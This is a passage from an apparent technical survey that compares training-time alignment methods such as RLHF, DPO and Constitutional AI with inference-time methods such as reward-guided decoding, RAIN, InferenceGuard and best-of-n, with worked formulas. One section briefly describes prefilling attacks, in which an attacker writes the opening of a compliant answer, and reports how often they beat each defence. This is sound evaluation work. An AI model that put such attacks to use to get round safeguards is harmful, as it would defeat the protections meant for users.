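RLHF and a system prompt differ on every criterion, which makes them good examples of the two classes. One version of unlearning matches RLHF, and another matches a system prompt. The other methods match RLHF on some criteria and a system prompt on others. Best-of-n and Aligner have the same answers throughout the table, so Zhang, Bai and colleagues are consistent in treating them alike. Their disagreement with Wang and colleagues is over whether preparation or the state of the answering model should decide the class.

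Whether a method changes the model's weights is the better criterion, because the answer does not depend on the number of requests or a particular user's aims. However, it puts a written instruction in the same class as a corrector that takes a lot of compute to train. The label "inference-time" therefore does not imply that a method needs little compute, is quick to set up or uses no training data. Nor does changing the weights guarantee that the behaviour will persist without help at inference time, as Chain of Hindsight illustrates.

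### What sorting by time is good for

Other surveys don't use timing as their main division. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment and Safety in Large Language Models*, organise theirs around aims, evaluation and techniques. They begin with helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty and the conflicts among them. For example, a complete and honest answer to a question about weapons may be dangerous. Separate chapters then cover fine-tuning and RLHF, DPO and its relatives, more efficient forms of fine-tuning, and the measurement of uncertainty. This arrangement helps a reader decide what a model should do and how to check that it does. Knowing when a method is applied doesn't help with either, since an inference-time method such as a system prompt can make a model more or less honest.

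Wang and colleagues have a second scheme that also ignores time. It divides methods into value learning, in which a system learns a reward function that represents what people want, and imitation learning, in which it copies examples of good behaviour. They argue that putting examples in a prompt is a kind of imitation learning with the weights frozen, because the model infers from the examples what sort of answer is wanted and continues in the same way. Fine-tuning a model on twenty careful medical answers and pasting those answers into its prompt would then belong to the same class. This grouping reflects a real similarity in what the model learns from, but it hides the difference a company would notice first, which is that it can withdraw the prompt in a minute.

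The best argument for sorting methods by time is that it is simple and roughly matches what people can do. A hospital that rents a model through a company's interface usually can't retrain it. Pan and colleagues study training-free methods mainly because of this restriction, the cost of retraining, and the risk that retraining will overwrite useful knowledge. They acknowledge that adapters, small sets of extra trained weights, have made fine-tuning much cheaper, but point out that a developer still needs data and access to the model. The hospital can get a usable answer from Xie and colleagues' decision tree after two questions.

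Training and inference-time methods are also commonly used for different jobs. According to *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, training suits broad and stable default behaviour, while inference-time controls can follow rules that change over time or differ between countries. Some filters also record the policy applied to a request and its estimated risk, so auditors can examine individual decisions. The preprint recommends using both training and inference-time controls, because the latter are brittle when the underlying model is poor.

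The match between timing and access is only approximate. The preprint treats changes to token probabilities as an external control that works even on models available only through an interface. Pan and colleagues say that methods acting during decoding often need access to the model's internals, which rules out many closed models. Both can be right, because it depends on what the company reveals. DExperts, for example, needed only the token probabilities that OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 returned. If an interface returns only text, a customer can use only prompts, filters, reranking and correctors such as Aligner. Activation steering is also an inference-time method, but the hospital could not use it on a rented model, just as it could not run RLHF on one.

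## Methods that change the model's weights

A company that controls its model's weights, unlike a hospital that rents one, can train a behaviour into the model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the standard recipe, which turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT by fine-tuning it on example answers and then applying RLHF. Developers have since added some steps and replaced others, but most of their methods still use the same few formulas.

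### Example answers

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the weights to make a given response y to a prompt x more probable. The loss for one example is

L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

with the sum running over the tokens of the response. Suppose that a doctor's answer for the medical assistant begins "This treatment may", and that the model gives "may" a probability of 0.4. That token adds −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the token adds only 0.11. "Will" becomes less probable too, because the probabilities must add up to 1, but nothing in the example marks it as a mistake.

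Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step. The loss on held-out examples began to worsen after one pass through the data, but people gave higher ratings to models trained for longer, so the team made 16 passes. How well a model predicts example answers token by token is evidently an imperfect guide to what people like. Datasets have since grown. Lambert suggests about a million prompts, and says that large sets of model-written answers now work best on most tasks.

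### Comparisons and the reward model

For the next step, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred response y_w and a rejected one y_l. The reward model gives every response a score r, and the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of choice, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

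P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the reward model scores a cautious answer at 2 and an overconfident one at 1, it predicts that an annotator will prefer the cautious answer with probability σ(1), or about 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator prefers the cautious answer and 1.31 if they prefer the overconfident one. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change it.

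The scores reflect the limits of the people whose rankings trained the reward model. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings they had been trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other contractors. This is good evidence that the contractors had similar preferences, but the group was small. Their judgments also depended on their instructions, which prioritized helpfulness during training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

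### The RLHF objective

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(P ‖ P₀)

E[ r(x, y) ] is the average reward of the model's responses, P is the model in training, and P₀ is the fine-tuned model it started from. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from P₀. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety, since the model could otherwise settle on a single high-scoring answer.

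Suppose the medical assistant has only two possible answers to a question, a cautious one with reward 1 and an overconfident one with reward 0. It initially gives them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and β is 0.72. Without training, the model scores 0.20. If it always gives the cautious answer, it scores 1 − 0.72 × 1.61, or about −0.16, where 1.61 is the KL divergence from the starting model. That is worse than no training. If it gives each answer half the time, it scores 0.5 − 0.72 × 0.22, or about 0.34, and no other mixture scores higher.

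The best distribution has an exact formula. Writing out the KL divergence turns the objective for one prompt into

E[ r − β log( P / P₀ ) ] = −β × E[ log( P / ( P₀ × exp(r/β) ) ) ]

The expression P₀ × exp(r/β) is not yet a probability distribution, because its values need not add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, Z(x), makes it one:

P\*(y | x) = P₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The objective then equals β log Z(x) − β × KL(P ‖ P\*). Training cannot affect the first term. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the optimum is P = P\*.

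In the example, exp(1 / 0.72) is about 4, so the cautious answer gets 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and the overconfident one gets 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, which makes the odds even. With a β of 0.1, the multiplier would be about 22,000 and the assistant would almost always be cautious. The formula has the same form as the Bayes' rule correction in FUDGE, with exp(r/β) in place of the classifier's probability. In both, a response that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero. The formula doesn't involve the model's weights, so a sampling method such as best-of-n can target much the same distribution.

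Developers can't compute P\* directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. Instead, the model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The cycle repeats with the updated model. P\* is the target of this process, but the trained model may not match it. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, point out that developers don't always include the KL penalty and rarely train until the model stops improving. Even without the penalty, the model usually stays fairly close to P₀, because it starts there.

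### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip the separate reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( P\*(y | x) / P₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

The last term is unknown, but it is the same for any two responses to one prompt, and the preference loss depends only on the difference between their rewards. The term therefore cancels. Substituting the rest into that loss gives the loss for DPO:

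L = −log σ( β log( P(y_w | x) / P₀(y_w | x) ) − β log( P(y_l | x) / P₀(y_l | x) ) )

The developer can now train the language model on preference pairs almost as in supervised fine-tuning. At the start P equals P₀, so the expression inside σ is zero and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler loss without this weighting, the model answered a request to summarise a forum post by repeating the word "when".

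DPO and RLHF agree in the medical example. If annotators choose the cautious answer 73% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the expression inside σ equals 1. With β at 0.72, this again gives the two answers even odds. If annotators always chose the cautious answer, the loss would keep falling as the model favored that answer more strongly, and β alone would not stop the model from drifting.

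On models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising posts and holding short dialogues. Lambert recalls that the paper appeared in May 2023, but the first breakthrough models came months later, after developers found that DPO needed a lower learning rate, which makes each update to the weights smaller. DPO still differs from RLHF mainly because it usually learns from a fixed set of preference pairs, while reinforcement learning gets feedback on whatever the model currently writes.

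### Where the judgements come from

Constitutional AI keeps this mathematics but takes its judgements about harm from an AI instead of people. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started with a model trained only to be helpful. When asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. The team prompted the model to identify what was harmful in its reply, then prompted it again to rewrite the reply. The new version warned about privacy and the law. The team repeated this with different written principles and fine-tuned a model on the final versions. That model then wrote pairs of answers, and an AI judge chose the better answer in each pair according to a principle. The team used these choices to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, along with human labels for helpfulness.

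The critique stage alone would be an inference-time method, but fine-tuning on the rewritten replies builds the improvement into the weights, so later answers need no critique.

About ten principles replaced tens of thousands of human labels about harm, and crowdworkers preferred the resulting model to one trained on such labels. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the earlier labellers had rewarded evasive replies, while the evaluators were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. Part of the gain may therefore come from a better-specified aim rather than from the AI judge.

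AI feedback, the general name for this approach, is now routine, largely because it is cheap. Lambert says a human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, while an AI comparison costs less than a cent. He describes human judgements as noisier and AI judgements as more biased. More data can average out noise but not a bias that every label shares, so the model learns that bias.

Some tasks don't require preference judgments. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks a mathematical answer or runs the model's code. Rubrics, which list criteria for one prompt, fall between preference judgments and program checks. If a user requests five obscure museum artifacts, a rubric might require exactly five, each from a different culture, and an AI judge checks the answer against the list. OpenAI's deliberative alignment uses a written policy in training reasoning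 models.

### Current recipes and the inference inside them

Lambert traces how developers have combined these steps.

| Model | Steps, in order |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | fine-tuning on example answers; reward model; reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | fine-tuning on about 1 million examples; DPO on about 1 million pairs; reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts |
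| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | fine-tuning on over 100,000 reasoning samples; large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards; fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, many selected by rejection sampling; reinforcement learning with both verifiable and preference rewards |
| DeepSeek V4 (2026) | fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of separate specialists; distillation into one model |

The last recipe has become popular, though not universal. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes separate experts for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. To combine them, the developers have a single student model write its own responses and train it to match the experts' token probabilities, with KL divergence as the loss. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas a reward model gives one score for a whole response. Lambert reports that Kimi K3 had nine such experts and NVIDIA's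 Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten.

This training includes a great deal of inference, because the model has to write responses before they can be scored. For the Olmo 3 reasoning model with 32 billion weights, Ettinger and colleagues used 20 servers to generate responses and 8 to update the weights. The 8 spent three-quarters of their time waiting for data, so generation took about five times as much computation as the updates, and about fourteen times as much in another run. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop the same models, likewise finds that generation accounts for most of the time and energy used in reinforcement learning. Preparing synthetic training data took another 4.9 million processor-hours. This is the same kind of computation that serves users, except that its output is used to update the weights.

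The way a model is trained can also affect how well inference-time methods work on it. Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied a form of distillation in which one model is both student and teacher, and the teacher sees a correct answer in its prompt. On science questions, this gave better first-attempt accuracy than reinforcement learning, but further attempts solved few additional questions. The training had made the model's answers more alike, which would give best-of-n less variety to choose from.

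### Benefits and costs of changing the weights

Once training is over, the behaviour requires no extra computation per request. Training may even make a smaller model sufficient. InstructGPT's contractors preferred outputs from its version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Ouyang and colleagues also compared training with prompting. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for a good prompt for GPT-3, and the team used the best one they found. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to the prompted GPT-3 71% of the time. The prompt therefore closed part of the gap, but for a model that nobody had trained to follow instructions. InstructGPT was also more truthful than GPT-3 even when the prompt didn't ask it to be, and it often followed instructions about code, which were rare in its training.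 Some gains still depended on the prompt, such as the 25% reduction in toxic output, which came when the prompt asked the model to be respectful.

Training needs data and can be unstable. Wang and colleagues call RLHF notorious for instability, and Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

The model can also lose abilities. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the reinforcement learning greatly reduced this loss. How much a model loses also depends on the training method. In one experiment that Lambert describes, a model learned to navigate streets using directions such as "north" and then took a test that used "left" and "right". Reinforcement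 learning raised its accuracy per step from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%. A second study attributes reinforcement learning's advantage to training on the model's own responses, which keeps each update close to what the model already does. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on the new task, closely predicted how much the model forgot of older tasks.

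Revising a model's behaviour is also slow because the developer has to train the model again, and later tuning may undo the result. Bai and colleagues wanted AI feedback partly to avoid collecting new human labels for each new aim, but AI labels don't remove the need to retrain. One way to avoid retraining is to train the model on several behaviours that can be selected later, as Chain of Hindsight does. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that its refusal boundary can become stricter for users flagged as potentially high-risk. To protect against cyber abuse, OpenAI combines trained refusals with classifiers that run alongside the model and with detection after the fact.

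## Methods that act while text is generated

A company that can't retrain a model can still shape its answers before, during or after generation. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods for doing this by the level at which they work. Token-level methods influence the choice of each token and generally need the model's next-token probabilities or the raw scores behind them. "Meta-generation" methods call the model from a larger program, such as one that requests several proofs and then prompts the model to pick the best. They often need only the model's text.

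### Before decoding: rules and worked examples

The intervention that needs the fewest resources is to change the text the model reads, for example with a system prompt. OPO, a method that Pan and colleagues describe, looks up relevant rules and adds them to the prompt, which suits values that vary with time and place. The medical assistant could receive the prescribing rules of each user's country. P-Aligner rewrites the user's request according to fixed principles before the model receives it. These methods need only text access, but the added text takes up part of the model's limited input, and very long prompts can make its answers drift.

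URIAL tries to replace post-training with a prompt. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first measured what post-training had changed. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 prompts, then checked how the base model ranked each token of those answers. The base model ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% among its top three. The others mostly concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", and the two models differed most near the start of an answer. Lin and colleagues concluded that base models already have most of the knowledge an assistant needs. The measurement somewhat overstates how closely the base model matches the chat model, because at each step the base model continued the chat model's text rather than its own. A few tokens can also matter a great deal, since replacing "can" with "cannot" turns help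 into refusal.

Their prompt describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and gives three sample exchanges, for a total of 1,011 tokens. In one exchange, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The sample answer comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something constructive. Because the prompt never changes, the software can process it once and store the resulting activations, which removes most of the extra computation from later requests.

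Lin and colleagues had OpenAI models score the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness and safety. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues later tested URIAL on MT-Bench in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024). Each MT-Bench item consists of a question and a follow-up, and the answers are scored from 1 to 10.

| Model | Test | Base model with URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
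|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Lin and colleagues (1–5) | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | Lin and colleagues (1–5) | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | Lin and colleagues (1–5) | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Llama 3 70B | MT-Bench (1–10) | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | MT-Bench (1–10) | 6.50 | 8.99 |

URIAL therefore matched the tuned models of 2023 on its creators' own test but fell well behind stronger models. With GPT-4, it scored 7.96 on the first question, against 8.96 for the tuned version, and 5.04 on the follow-up, against 9.03. One likely reason for the larger gap on the follow-up is that every example in the prompt ended after a single answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, the follow-up score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73.

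The examples also account for less of the improvement than the first results suggested. Lin and colleagues had set the temperature to zero and penalised repetition. With those settings, the base version of a later Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first questions without any examples, and 7.00 with URIAL.

Zhao and colleagues then compared prompting and fine-tuning using the same examples, in sets ranging from 3 to 4,000. This is a fairer test of the two classes of method than a comparison with commercial chat models, whose developers used far more data. With high-quality examples, the two methods did almost equally well on first questions. On follow-up questions, fine-tuning was clearly better, and the prompted models did worse than the base model did with no examples. URIAL also needs a base model, which companies may not offer to customers. Zhao and colleagues got access to GPT-4's base model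 through a special programme for researchers.

### Choosing each token with a reward model

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, use a reward model to guide decoding directly. Their software repeats four steps for every token:

1. Take the k tokens that the language model considers most probable.
2. Append each one to the text so far and have the reward model score the result.
3. Calculate a total for each token v: s(v) = P(v | text so far) + w × r(text so far, v).
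4. Keep the token with the highest total.

The weight w sets the strength of the guidance, and when w is zero, the procedure is ordinary greedy decoding. Suppose the medical assistant has written "This treatment", and the next word could be "will", with a probability of 0.6 and a reward of 0.1, or "may", with a probability of 0.4 and a reward of 0.4. With w at 1.5, "will" scores 0.75 and "may" scores 1.0, so the software writes "may".

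FUDGE-style classifier guidance multiplies the two quantities, so it rarely chooses a very improbable token. ARGS adds them, so a token with a probability of 0.001 and a reward of 0.7 would score about 1.05 and beat "may", even if it made no sense in the sentence. Restricting the choice to the k most likely tokens gives some protection against this. In the experiments, too large a weight made the text less coherent and eventually lowered the reward, perhaps because the software picked tokens that scored well immediately but led to poor continuations.

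On a version of LLaMA 7B, the method raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding. Some gain was almost certain because the same reward model guided the text and graded it. In a more informative, independent check, GPT-4 compared answers to 300 prompts and rated the guided ones as better or equal 64.33% of the time. The software needs the model's token probabilities, and with k set to 10, it uses the reward model to evaluate ten candidates for every token written. Raising k to 40 changed the results little.

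### Why unfinished text is hard to score

Developers usually train reward models on complete responses. *GenARM*, presented at a 2025 conference, argues that this makes them unsuitable for scoring the next token. Like the classifier in FUDGE, the scorer has to anticipate how the text will end, so the search needs the average reward of the answers that could follow:

Q(text so far, v) = E[ r(finished answer) ]

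The assistant might continue the fragment "This treatment will" overconfidently 70% of the time, for a reward of 0, and cautiously 30% of the time, for a reward of 1. The fragment's value is then its expected reward, 0.3. That value depends on how the software chooses the later tokens. Under strong guidance, the assistant might nearly always continue the same fragment cautiously, and its value would be close to 1.

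One way to estimate the average is to finish the answer many times. SITAlign, the method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), samples completions for each candidate token and scores them. This is accurate in principle but takes a great deal of computation. For a 128-token reply with ten candidates at each step and one completion per candidate, the completions alone would add about 81,000 tokens, or 635 times the length of the reply.

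SITAlign also changes the search objective to maximising one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others above a threshold. In a preliminary test, GPT-4 judged roughly 90% of the responses above a certain harmlessness score to be harmless, so pushing that score higher would have gained little.

Another solution is to train a scorer specifically for partial responses. *GenARM* does this with a reward model that predicts the reward of each next token. This removes the need for trial completions, but adds a training stage to a method used partly to avoid training.

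### Searching in blocks and turning back

A search can also score longer pieces of text. Blockwise search samples several versions of the next block, keeps the one that a reward model scores highest and continues from there. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, suspected that the opening of an answer matters most, so they sampled more versions of the early blocks. For an answer of four blocks, a uniform schedule might sample three versions of each, while theirs might sample six, three, two and one. Both schedules generate twelve blocks, as much text as three complete answers.

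The tests covered eight models and four sets of prompts on harmlessness, positive film reviews and school mathematics. GPT-4.1 compared each guided answer with an unguided one from the same model. With the same computing budget, adaptive search had a higher win rate than best-of-30 in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and prompt set. Its lead ranged from about 1 percentage point to 23.5 points, with the largest for Mistral 7B on mathematics (77.2% against 53.7%). The exception was Pythia 6.9B on mathematics, where each method won about a fifth of the comparisons.

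Concentrating on the opening is appealing because the reward scores varied most there. On 50 prompts, their variance fell by nearly 46% from the first block to the second. But partial scores were also least correlated with final scores at the first block, and the correlation rose in later blocks. The software therefore has to make its most important choice when the scores are least reliable, and it can't revise a block after accepting it.

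Li, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *RAIN*, allow the search to go back, and they use the language model itself as the judge. The software samples several short continuations and follows one. It then gives the model a multiple-choice question about whether the text is harmful, counting "harmless" as +1 and "harmful" as −1. It asks twice with the options swapped and takes the average, so a model that always picked option A would give a score of 0. The software records the score, rewinds to where it started and explores again, choosing the continuation with the highest value of

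v + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

Here v is the average score of the texts explored from a continuation, p is the continuation's probability, n is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to all the candidates, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. Suppose the search tries "will" first and gets −1. With c at 1, "will" now has a value of −1 + 0.6 × 1 / 2 = −0.7. The untried "may" has a value of 0 + 0.4 × 1 / 1 = 0.4, so the search tries "may" next. After enough exploration, the software chooses the next piece of text, favouring the continuations it visited most.

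RAIN raised LLaMA 30B's share of harmless answers from 82% to 97% without making them less helpful. It needs no reward model or preference data, but it uses a small trained model to recognise similar continuations, so that one judgement can update several of them. The model must repeatedly generate and evaluate text for each piece of the final answer, and the software must be able to restart the model from any point. Because the model evaluates its own text, RAIN can also miss errors that the model doesn't recognise. For example, if the medical assistant doesn't recognise that a dose is dangerous, it will approve its own advice to take it.

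### Using the reward model's gradients

All these searches choose among continuations that the model proposes. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, let the reward model propose tokens too. Their software watches the entropy of the next-token probabilities, a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ p × log p

If the next token is either "will", with probability 0.6, or "may", with probability 0.4, the entropy is about 0.67. In safety tests, a threshold of 1.5 worked best, which is roughly the entropy of a choice among four or five equally likely tokens. When the entropy exceeds the threshold, the software uses the reward model's gradient to estimate how a different token at that point would change the score. It inserts the most promising token and lets the language model continue. After several attempts, it keeps the segment with the highest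 reward.

Lin and Zhang tested this on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained. For the safety test, they used prefilling attacks, in which the attacker writes the opening of a compliant answer and the model has to continue it.

| Method | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless questions refused | Correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a hard knowledge test | Time for 100 MMLU-Pro questions |
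|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 54.0% | 6.0% | 44.1% | not reported |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 4.0% | 51.4% | 1,455 minutes |
| Best-of-64 | 34.3% | 0.4% | 52.5% | 1,293 minutes |
| Gradient guidance | 26.2% | 3.6% | 54.0% | 367 minutes |

About a quarter of the attacks still succeeded against the full method, compared with 38% when the same segment-by-segment procedure ran without the gradients, so most of the advantage over best-of-n came from the proposed tokens. The method was faster than best-of-64 on long answers because it intervened only occasionally, but slower on short ones (252 minutes compared with 201). It also needs more access than ARGS because it calculates gradients inside the reward model as well as reading the language model's probabilities.

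### InferenceGuard and its guarantee

The methods so far make a good answer more likely but don't guarantee one. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) prove a safety guarantee and build a method called InferenceGuard on it. As the answer grows, a cost model assigns safety costs of zero or more, and the software tracks how much remains of a total budget set by the developer. Ignoring the discounting of later costs, a budget of 10 would have 3 left after costs of 4 and 3. If the budget runs out, the theory gives the answer an infinite penalty.

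If a way of choosing tokens minimises the average penalty, and that minimum is finite, then its answers stay within the budget "almost surely", meaning with probability 1. This is because if even one answer in a million exceeded the budget, its infinite penalty would make the average infinite.

The proof assumes that the penalties and the model's internal states satisfy continuity conditions, and that those states contain all the information needed to predict what follows. The theorem requires a finite minimum, which means the model must be able to produce a safe answer to the prompt. It covers only the best possible way of choosing tokens, which the software may not find. "Safe" means within the cost model's budget, so the guarantee does not cover harm that the cost model misses.

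In practice, InferenceGuard replaces infinity with a large number and samples a limited set of blocks. A small trained network, the critic, reads the model's activations and predicts whether each unfinished answer will stay within the budget and how helpful it will be. Ji and colleagues trained the critic on five responses to each of 37,400 prompts. On test prompts, 100% of the answers stayed within the budget with Beaver 7B, which already had safety training, but only 91.04% did with Alpaca 7B, which had none, so the practical version doesn't always enforce the limit in the theorem. Ji and colleagues leave deliberate attacks to future work. The critic needs the model's activations, so a customer who rents a model through an ordinary interface can't use it.

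### After decoding: selection and revision

Best-of-n generates n complete answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest. It needs only the generating model's text output, so a hospital could use it with a rented model and its own reward model. The temperature must be above zero, or the answers would all be the same. The answers can be generated in parallel, so the user waits about as long as the slowest one takes. However, the hospital pays for all n and can't display any text until it has compared them.

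Best-of-n can fail because none of the samples is good. If only one answer in a thousand is acceptable, 64 samples have about a 6% chance of including one. The reward model can also pick the wrong answer, and a larger n gives it more chances to score a flawed answer highly. Lin and Zhang found that best-of-64 reduced the attack success rate only from 67.8% to 65.9% when they used the smaller Llama 3.2 3B and a weaker reward model.

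In revision, the software asks the model, or a separate corrector such as Aligner, to find faults in a single draft and rewrite it, sometimes more than once. This can help when every draft has the same fault, for example if the medical assistant never mentions when to see a doctor. Revision also needs only text. But the draft, critique and rewrite must be generated in sequence, so the waiting times add up. Weaker models may be unable to criticise their answers usefully or follow the criticism, and a mistaken criticism can spoil a correct answer.

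### What these methods need from training

Reward-guided methods avoid retraining the language model for each new aim, but someone must first train a reward model. Before testing ARGS, Khanov and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on preferred responses and then trained a reward model on the same dataset, which has 112,000 training examples. These are the first two stages of RLHF, so ARGS replaces only the reinforcement learning. DPO could have used the same data.

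Once the reward models exist, changing the aim is easy. Quamar and colleagues show that a developer can combine two of them,

R = λ × r₁ + (1 − λ) × r₂

and adjust λ from one request to the next. For the medical assistant, r₁ might measure caution and r₂ brevity.

The language model must also be able to give good answers, and training makes them more likely. Quamar and colleagues compared several small models with the unguided Llama 405B on prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness, again with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Plain Llama 3.1 8B won 42.0% of the comparisons. Adaptive search raised this to 71.1%, nearly the same as a DPO-trained version without search (70.9%). The DPO-trained version with search won 84.8%. These figures probably overstate the benefit of search somewhat, because its reward model was trained partly on the dataset the prompts came from.

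## When training and sampling give the same outputs

Llama 3.1 8B with a reward-guided search won about as many comparisons as a DPO-trained version without the search. But two systems can win equally often with quite different answers. A stricter test of whether training-time and inference-time methods are fundamentally different is whether a trained model can give each answer the same probability as sampling does. Best-of-n is the easiest inference-time method to test this way because its output probabilities have an exact formula.

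### How far best-of-n moves a model

Call the model that generates the samples the starting model. Let F(y) be the probability that one of its answers scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of n independent answers scores no higher than y only if all n of them do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that all n score lower than y gives the probability that best-of-n returns y:

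Pₙ(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

Suppose that the model has so many possible answers that it practically never writes the same one twice, and that no two answers have the same reward. Each answer then has a rank u between 0 and 1, the share of the starting model's answers that it beats. For a single answer, every rank is equally likely. For the best of n, the probability density is n uⁿ⁻¹, so the KL divergence from the starting model is

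KL = ∫ n uⁿ⁻¹ log( n uⁿ⁻¹ ) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

The win rate is the probability that the best-of-n answer beats a single fresh answer from the starting model. All n + 1 answers are equally likely to be the best, so the win rate is n/(n + 1). For n = 4, the KL divergence is about 0.64 and the win rate is 0.8. For n = 64, they are about 3.17 and 0.98.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its simplest case is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which has a higher reward. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n samples are the worse one, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the better output becomes almost certain and the KL divergence approaches its maximum of log 2, or about 0.69, but the formula gives 5.9 for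 n = 1,000 and keeps rising. The win rate against the starting model approaches 0.75, because the starting model also gives the better output half the time and a tie counts as half a win.

The formula is accurate when even the most likely answer is so improbable that n samples are unlikely to contain a repeat. That is a reasonable assumption for a long essay but not for "What is the capital of France?", one of the prompts that Beirami and colleagues tried on Google's Gemma 9B. Studies that plotted win rate against the formula therefore made best-of-n look less efficient than it was.

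### Three answers compared

Suppose the medical assistant has three possible answers to a question. An overconfident answer has a reward of 0, a cautious one has a reward of 1, and a cautious one that also explains when to see a doctor has a reward of 2. The starting model gives them with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

Take a model that produces three outputs with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and rewards 0, 1 and 2. The RLHF optimum multiplies each probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the products to sum to 1. With β at 1, the products are 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74, so rescaling divides each by their sum, 1.98. Best-of-4 draws four samples and keeps the one with the highest reward, which gives the three outputs probabilities of 0.7⁴, 0.9⁴ − 0.7⁴ and 1 − 0.9⁴.

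| | Starting model | RLHF optimum, β = 1 | RLHF optimum, β = 0.85 | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident (reward 0) | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Cautious (reward 1) | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Cautious, with advice (reward 2) | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Average reward | 0.40 | 1.02 | 1.15 | 1.10 |
| KL divergence from the starting model | 0 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Win rate against the starting model | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

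Best-of-4 has a higher average reward than the RLHF optimum with β at 1, but it is also further from the starting model. Lowering β to 0.85 makes the KL divergences equal, and RLHF then has the higher average reward, because the RLHF optimum is by definition the distribution with the highest average reward for its KL divergence. Best-of-4 still has a slightly higher win rate. In a similar example with three outputs, Beirami and colleagues also found that the two methods could produce very different distributions with almost the same win rate for a given KL divergence.

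The distributions differ because RLHF depends on the size of the rewards, while best-of-n depends only on their order. If the reward of the third answer rose from 2 to 10, best-of-4 would return each answer as often as before, but RLHF with β at 1 would return the third answer more than 99.9% of the time.

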